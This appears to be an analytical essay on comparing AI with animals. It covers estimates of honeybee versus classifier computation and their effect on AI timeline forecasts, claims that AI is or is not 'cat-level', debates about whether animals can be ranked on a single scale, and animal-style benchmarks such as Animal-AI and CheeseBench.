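The table gives the bee's computation divided by the classifier's. Each row after the first changes a single assumption.

| Assumption | Four-layer network (55.5%) | Lee and colleagues' classifier (72.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 770 | 21 |
| The bee decides in 1.5 seconds, not 5 | 230 | 6 |
| The task takes a tenth of the mushroom bodies | 77 | 2 |
| The task takes the whole brain | 2,300 | 62 |
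| A signal at a synapse costs 1 FLOP, not 10 | 610 | 16 |
| A signal at a synapse costs 100 FLOP | 2,400 | 63 |
| A neuron costs 100 FLOP/s, not 10,000 | 180 | 5 |
| A neuron costs 1,000,000 FLOP/s | 59,000 | 1,600 |
| The classifier processes five pictures, not one | 150 | 4 |

Assuming less computation per synapse would barely change the bee's total, because more than three quarters of it comes from determining when neurons fire. That part of the estimate is also the least certain. One reader cited research in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron, which would favour the higher figures if bee neurons are as complicated.

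The one-tenth figure for the mushroom bodies comes from Carlsmith, who guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of their visual cortex to classify images. The last row is adjusted because a bee in the maze had to look at a sample and four other pictures, while Shor assumed that the classifier had already processed its examples.

Changing two assumptions together can reverse the result. If the bee decides in 1.5 seconds with a tenth of its mushroom bodies, it uses less computation than Lee and colleagues' classifier, though still about 23 times as much as the four-layer network.

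### Training and the number of examples

Another reader pointed out that these figures leave out training. Lee and colleagues trained their 72.8% version for 21 rounds of 1,000 tasks, with 55 pictures in each task. Learning from a picture takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, so training took roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A bee's whole brain does about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in three days, about as long as the bees trained.

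By that count the two are almost equal, but the count is hard to defend. The classifier started from random settings, whereas the bee inherited eyes and a brain shaped by a very long period of evolution, and nobody knows how much of that evolution to count toward this task. The classifier's training can also be spread over millions of later pictures, while a bee's short life limits how often it can use what it learned.

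Bees look much better if we count training examples instead of operations. The classifier learned from 48,000 labelled photographs, 600 in each of 80 categories, while the bees trained on four pictures. The bees had already seen real flowers and landscapes, which must have helped, but the photographs showed these from unfamiliar angles, and the bees did no better on flowers than on the other categories. Shor thinks a bee's learning during its life may be more like GPT-3 picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt than like training a model. On that view, evolution did the equivalent of training, and nothing in the bees' maze experiment corresponds to the classifier's 48,000 photographs.

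### The bee's other abilities

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised three objections in a comment on Shor's post. Bees also use their eyes to judge depth and detect movement, while the classifier needs only the features that help it sort pictures. Bees can probably classify a wider range of images, such as stylised drawings. And a bee that knows the right answer may want to do something else, so it might recognise the correct picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time.

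The first objection is hard to answer. AI Impacts has collected experiments on what bees can learn, all with the same million neurons. After about 60 training runs, bees could choose which of two things matched a sample with 70% to 80% accuracy, even when the researchers switched from smells to colours. After about 30 trials, they could tell "above" from "below" with new shapes around 75% of the time. Chance was 50% in both experiments. When researchers put a reward under plexiglass with a string attached, 2 of 110 bees worked out without help that they could pull it out. The classifier can do none of this. Shor agreed that the comparison was probably more unfair to bees on this point than on any other, but did not know how to correct for it.

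There is some evidence for the third objection too. Either poor motivation or poor eyesight would explain why the bees missed 40% of exact copies. Zhang's team published separate results for two bees, which chose correctly 76% and 85% of the time on the last set of new pictures. Those two may not be typical, but they show that 60% is not the limit of what a bee can see or learn.

Shah guessed that these objections reduced the advantage by a factor of about 50, so that transformative AI would need about 20 times less computation than a human brain, rather than 1,000 times less. Shah kept some advantage because such an AI would need to be fairly general, but probably not as general as a person. This figure of 20 is unrelated to the corrected figure for the classifier's computation, which is also 20.

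### How bees see by moving

Newer research casts doubt on the idea that the bees judged small, blurred pictures from the second chamber. MaBouDi, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*, filmed bumblebees learning to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. From a distance, the bees did no better than chance at choosing which sign to approach first. They then flew to within 1 to 5 centimetres of a sign and scanned a small part of it, usually near the bottom, for about a second and a half before landing or moving on. Honeybees had failed the same task in earlier experiments that made them decide from a fixed distance.

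If Zhang's honeybees also took a closer look before landing, they saw more detail than 20 by 20 points, and poor eyesight explains less of their low score. It is uncertain whether they did, because bumblebees are a different species and two black signs are much simpler than photographs.

A second team with some of the same members simulated the process in *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025). They built a model of a bee's visual system and let it scan the two signs. The model identified the signs correctly at least 96% of the time when it scanned only their lower half at a bee's normal speed, but only about 60% when it stayed still. A version with just 36 neurons passing visual information to the mushroom bodies still did better than chance on the signs, on mirrored spirals and on human faces. But the model could not learn patterns with different stripes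 in each quarter, which real bees can learn.

These results suggest that simple recognition may take far less than a third of a bee's brain, which would narrow the gap with the classifier. They also make the gap harder to interpret, because a bee does part of the work by flying, which a count of operations in its brain doesn't include. Lars Chittka, who worked on both studies, says in the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* that speculating about brain size and intelligence makes no sense without knowing which computations a task requires.

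### What would have counted against the premise

Shor expected bees to be more efficient than the classifier but found the opposite. Shor still read the result as mild support for biological anchors, because Carlsmith's estimates are uncertain by about a factor of 100 and so a 1,000-fold gap did not seem very large. Shor added that a much larger gap would have made the method more suspect, but did not say how large.

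A thousandfold gap is outside a hundredfold uncertainty, so by that standard it should count slightly against the premise. But the standard may be too strict, because Carlsmith's ranges for synapses and neurons give anywhere from 2 × 10⁸ to 10¹² FLOP/s for a bee, a factor of about 5,000, before adding any guesses about the decision time or the share of the brain.

A rough calculation shows that the result is only weak evidence for or against the premise. Suppose that, if the premise is true, the measured gap follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on no gap, with a standard deviation of a factor of 100. If the premise is false, suppose that any gap up to a millionfold in either direction is equally likely on the same scale. A 1,000-fold gap is then slightly less likely if the premise is true than if it is false, while a 20-fold gap is about twice as likely if the premise is true.

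A stricter test would fix the computation and compare the scores. Lee and colleagues' classifier already beats the bees by about 18 percentage points with a twentieth of the bees' estimated computation, so a classifier with the full amount should do at least as well. The premise therefore seems to underrate machines on this one task. One reader proposed combining existing AI programs in a drone to see how much of a bee's behaviour it could reproduce, a test that would probably favour the bees.

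### The effect on Cotra's forecast

Shor also applied the result to Cotra's forecast. Dividing Carlsmith's range for the human brain by 1,000 gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for transformative AI. Using that range in Cotra's model, with everything else unchanged, moved the median date from around 2050 to around 2035. The change is so large partly because Cotra had assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain, so the middle of Shor's range is 10,000 times lower than her central estimate.

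Shor advised readers to move the date only to about 2045, and Shah's factor of 20 led to roughly the same year. But Shah got that factor by discounting a gap of 1,000. If we apply the same discount to the gap of about 20 for Lee and colleagues' classifier, transformative AI would need about 2.5 times as much computation as a brain. That is close to what Cotra assumed and would hardly change her date. With the four-layer network's gap, it would need about one-fifteenth as much computation as a brain, and the median would again be about 2045.

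## Judging claims that AI is as capable as a given animal

The honeybee comparison concerned a single task. Many people make much broader claims that AI as a whole has or hasn't reached the level of a rat, a cat or a chimpanzee. Such a claim can be true or false only if animals and machines can be placed on a common scale of ability, and it is far from clear that even animals alone can be placed on one.

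### Not as smart as a cat

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has made the best-known claims of this kind. *LLM vs. a cat?*, a post on the blog Language Log, reprints his message of February 2023 that AI will have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reaches the human level, and that "we are nowhere near that". The following year he told the Wall Street Journal that cats understand how the physical world works, keep lasting memories, plan ahead and can reason to some extent, and that AI could do none of this, as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports. By July 2026 he was using a humbler animal. In tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, he warns that no robot can yet match a rat's understanding of the physical world. (LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found a company that is building a different kind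 of AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.)

LeCun's claim that AI will match cats before it matches people is a testable prediction only under some definitions of human-level AI. If human-level AI must do everything a person can, it must understand the physical world at least as well as a cat, because people do. The order then follows from the definition, and no result could disprove it. If human-level AI only has to do most office work, AI could prove LeCun wrong by doing that work while still failing at something a cat can do, such as finding a toy under a sofa.

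The remarks contain no dates, so we can't use them to judge whether AI is ahead of schedule. The most testable part of LeCun's view is that language models are the wrong route to physical understanding. In a lecture in April 2026, he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A researcher could test this view by listing twenty things that cats do around a house and measuring each year whether robots controlled by language models improve at them as fast as the models improve on written tests.

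### From mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* shows intelligence as a line, with the "village idiot" and Einstein very close together and the chimpanzee and the mouse further down. Nick Bostrom used a similar line in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This picture implies that AI will take a long time to get from mouse to chimpanzee, then pass from the least able people to the most able so quickly that we may get little warning.

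*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) defends the spacing with measures such as neuron counts, but these support the prediction only on a logarithmic scale. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, a chimpanzee 28 billion and a person 86 billion. Suppose that AI takes ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee. If its equivalent neuron count grows by a constant percentage a year, it will reach the average person in about two more years and cross a 20% gap between people in under four months. If it instead gains a constant number of neurons a year, getting from chimpanzee to person will take about 21 years, and crossing the gap between people about six more. Computing power has grown by percentages, which favours the first case, but nobody knows whether ability follows neuron counts on either scale.

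Testing the line against history requires dates for several points on it, and we don't have dates for the lower ones. Some people have called GPT-2 (2019) roughly chimpanzee-level and GPT-4 (2023) better than the least able people. On the line, that seemed to imply an AI Einstein soon after GPT-4. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than three and a half years after GPT-4, almost as long as the gap between the two models. If the labels are right, the human range isn't tiny. But they are guesses, since GPT-2 could write paragraphs, which chimpanzees can't, but lacked the abilities chimpanzees do have.

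We have better dates for mathematics. AI solved half the problems in the MATH benchmark in June 2022 and its first Millennium problem in September 2026, so it went from contest problems to famous open ones in a little over four years. That was much faster than most forecasters expected, as Yudkowsky's line would suggest. We can't say whether it was fast compared with progress from mouse level to chimpanzee level, because we have no mathematics scores for either animal.

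### Whether animals form a scale

The idea of ranking animals goes back to Aristotle's ladder of nature. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked it in a 1969 paper, complaining that psychologists still compared living species as if they were successive stages of evolution. Cats did not descend from rats, and each species has evolved separately for millions of years. As the textbook writer Russ Dewey explains, the order rat, cat, monkey, human wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat.

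This is a strong objection to expecting AI to pass through a rat stage and then a cat stage, but a weaker one to ranking species by test results. We can rank cars by top speed even though none descends from the others. Gary Greenberg replied to Hodos and Campbell by defending a modified ladder based on levels of complexity.

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail went further and proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. He argued that when one species did better on a test, the cause could be a difference in eyesight, movement or motivation, which he called contextual variables. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that the response was mostly hostile, with two critics calling his hypothesis an epitaph for the field.

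Later evidence has mostly gone against Macphail. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, conclude from research on birds that species differ in intelligence. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a sorting task in which primates, but not pigeons, learn faster when they can attend to a single feature. But his hypothesis may be impossible to refute because, as *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out, researchers can never be sure that they have made the conditions right for every species. If Macphail was right, "rat-level", "cat-level" and "chimpanzee-level" AI are all the same level, and Yudkowsky's line has only two points, animals and people.

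Direct comparisons between species sometimes produce the expected order. In *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species*, humans, monkeys, tree shrews and rats had to pick out a flickering light. Humans did best, monkeys levelled off at about 85% correct and tree shrews at about 70%, and rats learned more slowly and did worse still.

Other comparisons don't fit a single ranking. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* compares results from a tool-use task with five conditions, though small differences in method make the comparison tentative. Orangutans rank above young children on this task because they passed every condition the children passed, plus one more, and cockatoos rank above crows for the same reason. But orangutans and cockatoos each passed a condition the other failed, so neither ranks above the other.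 Humans don't always come first either. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* reports that humans were the most accurate, at 97%, but the monkeys were readier to change a strategy they had learned.

### Brain size as a shortcut

If brain size predicted ability well, it could serve as a scale in place of all these tests. The largest study supporting this idea, a 2014 paper on self-control by Evan MacLean and colleagues, covered 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. In the other task, the animal found food in the same container several times, then watched a person move it to a different one. Species with larger brains tended to score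 higher, and absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to body size.

Studies of crows and their relatives soon weakened this result. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, which scored 100%, 97% and 92%. Great apes, whose brains are far larger, score about as high. Another team found that New Caledonian crows did better at the container task after being trained to follow a person's hand. Their earlier low scores were therefore partly due to not watching the hand, a problem that has little to do with self-control.

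Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued in a 2009 review that bigger brains often add more of the same, such as finer vision or more storage, without adding new kinds of thinking. A honeybee's million neurons fit in about a cubic millimetre, while the largest whale brains weigh around nine kilograms. *Arthropod Intelligence?* makes a similar argument about *Portia*, a group of small spiders that hunt other spiders. Brain size may still predict average scores across many species, but it is a poor basis for expecting a machine with as much computing power as a cat's brain to act like a cat.

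### Giving animals' tests to machines

A more direct approach is to give machines the tests that psychologists give animals. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes 300 such tasks, each in three versions, set in a simulated arena. The AI system sees the arena as pixels, moves and turns, and passes by collecting enough food before time runs out. In a 2019 competition, 60 teams had four months to train their systems. The teams knew which objects the arena could contain, but not the tasks.

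The table compares the best score in each category with the score of a very simple program that steers towards the colour of food and away from the colour of danger. The best scores may come from different entrants.

| Category | Simple program | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7% | 75.6% |
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| Detours around barriers | 0% | 31.1% |
| Mazes with many arms | 7.4% | 51.9% |
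| Working out where food must be | 0% | 25.9% |
| Waiting for a better reward | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Tracking objects that go out of sight | 0% | 25.6% |
| Comparing quantities | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Familiar tasks with changed colours or surprises | 26.7% | 54.4% |
| Acting while the lights are off | 28.9% | 57.8% |

The highest score was 88.4%, on Y-shaped mazes, but it is weak evidence of ability because a simple program that only follows colours scored 72.5%. The 25.6% for tracking hidden objects is more informative, since the same program scored zero there. No animals took the tests, so the results can show what the machines failed to do, but not which animal they matched.

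*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's AI systems on 40 of the tasks. The children played the tasks as an online game and had twice as long for each, to allow for slower reactions and playing in a web browser. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the AI systems 34%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching food in the open and choosing the better of two visible rewards, and the children did better on everything else. Both groups did badly at tool use, although at least six children solved each task.

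Language models did no better when they first tried these 40 tasks. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro controlled the simulated animal by writing short commands such as "turn 45 degrees". They completed some of the simplest tasks and almost none of the hard ones. Children clearly beat them, and they never beat the ten best competition entrants. Those models are now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

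The newest test, *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), produced the opposite result. It recreates nine standard experiments on rats and mice as small worlds drawn with text characters, and the models are not told the goal of any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves. These scores alone do not show that AI has overtaken the rat.

The evidence that Opus 4.7 performs as well as rodents is thin. It had only ten trials per experiment in each of three views of the world, and Bugaud counted only its best view for each experiment. If a model's true success rate were 70% in every view, the best of three sets of ten trials would average 82%. Using one fixed view lowers the models' scores by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, possibly below the rodents.

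Bugaud did not test rodents in these worlds either, but estimated their scores from published learning curves and calls them order-of-magnitude reference points. The 70% reference score for the shuttle box, in which a rat must cross to another compartment to avoid a shock, comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill. Inactive rats scored about 53%. In the water maze, a rat has to find a platform hidden under the surface, but the text map marks the platform with a symbol.

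The separate scores are more useful than the average. In the radial arm maze, which requires remembering which arms one has already visited, Opus 4.7 solved every trial, while rodents solve an estimated 70%. Smaller models had solved 10% at most, so this is real progress in keeping track of recent events. In the shuttle box, most of the leading models succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time, well below the rates for both groups of rats.

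### What makes a comparison unfair

Many of these problems come from differences between animals and machines that have nothing to do with the ability under test.

**Bodies and senses.** Mecattaf and colleagues' models received one picture after each command, so a model that turned halfway round could miss food it passed on the way, whereas children saw the whole turn. A careful comparison includes easy tasks that need the same movements and eyesight but not the ability in question. If a machine can't reach food in plain view, we can't infer anything about its memory from its failure to find hidden food. For this reason, Voudouris and colleagues left out AI systems and children that did badly on the four easiest tasks.

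**Motivation.** Animal tests rely on drives that the animal already has. Newly hatched chicks will search for a hidden object because they have imprinted on it, as they would on their mother. Machines do not imprint, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that researchers would have to build in a substitute before using the same test. A hungry rat and a bored cat will also put in different amounts of effort. Researchers can check for this by changing the reward. If the score changes, it partly measures how much the subject wants the reward.

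**Training history.** Bugaud's rodent figures come from animals that had completed 4 to 30 training sessions, while the models started without practice. But the models had probably read about these famous mazes. In *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, rats finished with higher scores than people on one task, apparently because the researchers stopped training the people as soon as they were clearly above chance. A fair comparison should include each side's prior experience, how each improved, and a test on something new to both. In tests by Voudouris and colleagues, AI systems did much worse on a simple food-finding task when the walls were oddly coloured.

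The choice of tasks can favor the AI or the animal. A dog would beat a language model at tracking scents but lose to it at reading text maps. People also tend to choose tasks that interest them. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows how this human point of view can distort how people interpret results. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks that draw on what both sides do well, fixing the list before anyone sees a score, and publishing each result separately.

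A system can fail a test of an ability it has. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies to machines an old distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on one occasion. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, because they failed when someone moved food inside a container behind a screen. The container turned out to be distracting them, according to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025), and other tests suggest that dogs do have the ability. Language models have likewise failed at long sums partly because they receive numbers in awkward chunks.

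It is just as easy to overestimate an ability. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues. Changing the format of a test without changing the ability it requires helps guard against both mistakes. Performance should drop if it relied on a trick, but not if the ability is real. In Bugaud's experiments, one small model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many moves it made at a time, so any single score would have been a poor estimate of what the model could do.

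Researchers also need to test people instead of assuming that people would pass. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging others against an inflated idea of human ability, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that this can distort comparisons with machines. For example, children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook to reach something until they are 8 to 10, even though the task looks simple. People also usually get help that models don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may receive instructions and practice rounds before a test that models take without preparation.

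The risk in allowing for all this is that someone who wants to defend a machine can always blame the test, as Macphail could always blame contextual variables. Anyone who blames the test should therefore predict what would happen if it were fixed. If awkward controls caused the failure, for example, better controls should raise the score, and if the score doesn't rise, that explanation has failed.

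### A theorem prover and a dog

Suppose an AI system can prove hard theorems but can't find a dropped glove in an unfamiliar house and bring it to its owner, which a trained dog can do. To put both on one scale, we have to decide how much each task counts. If theorems have a weight of *w* and gloves the remaining 1 − *w*, then

machine's score = 100 × *w*, dog's score = 100 × (1 − *w*).

The machine is ahead of the dog if *w* is more than one half and behind if it is less. No fact about the machine or the dog determines what *w* should be. Adding tasks doesn't help, because a list of seven household tasks and three proofs favours the dog, while a list with those numbers reversed favours the machine.

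Whether AI is ahead of schedule depends on the same choice. Suppose that in 2016 forecasters had expected the theorem in 2050 and the glove in 2021. The theorem came in 2026, after 10 years instead of 34, which is a pace multiplier of 3.4. The glove was expected to take 5 years and still hasn't been done after 10, so its multiplier is at most 0.5. The table combines the two multipliers in two reasonable ways, using 0.5 for the glove.

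| Weight on the theorem | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 1.30 |

If the theorem is given a weight of 25%, AI is ahead of schedule by one averaging method and behind by the other. Whether AI is ahead of schedule therefore can't be answered until someone chooses the tasks, their weights and how to average them.

If one system does better than another on every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. In the tool-use study, orangutans passed everything that young children passed, so no choice of weights could put the children ahead. Newer AI models often beat older ones in this way on written tests, so a single index can rank them fairly well. But a language model is far better than a cat at some tasks and far worse at others, so their ranking depends almost entirely on the weights.

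We could choose weights for a purpose, such as how much people would pay for each task. That would be a sensible way to measure usefulness, but it might rank a cat below a calculator, and LeCun clearly isn't comparing usefulness. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea of ranking all minds on a line. It argues that a system can make obvious mistakes and still have great general intelligence, or do superbly on one kind of task without having broad ability.

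### What animals can still show

Defenders of animal comparisons can keep most of their argument without ranking animals and machines on a single scale. A dog that tracks a hidden toy shows that the task can be done without language and with a brain that runs on a few watts. If machines fail at it in a fair test, they lack an ability that matters in homes and workshops, even if they can prove theorems.

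Tests of separate abilities have already found such gaps. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) describes 660 experiments, based partly on animal research, on 15 models that process images and text. Almost all the models did little better than chance at distinguishing the paths of moving objects, and some tended to answer that blue objects move faster than green ones. Developers can work on a specific fault like that and measure whether newer models still have it, which they can't do with a general claim that AI is "not as smart as a cat".

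LeCun's claim could become a forecast in the same way. For example, someone could predict a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 a robot in a house it has never seen will watch a toy roll behind a sofa and fetch it in at least eight of ten trials. Researchers would compare the robot with cats tested in the same room, using a toy the cats want.
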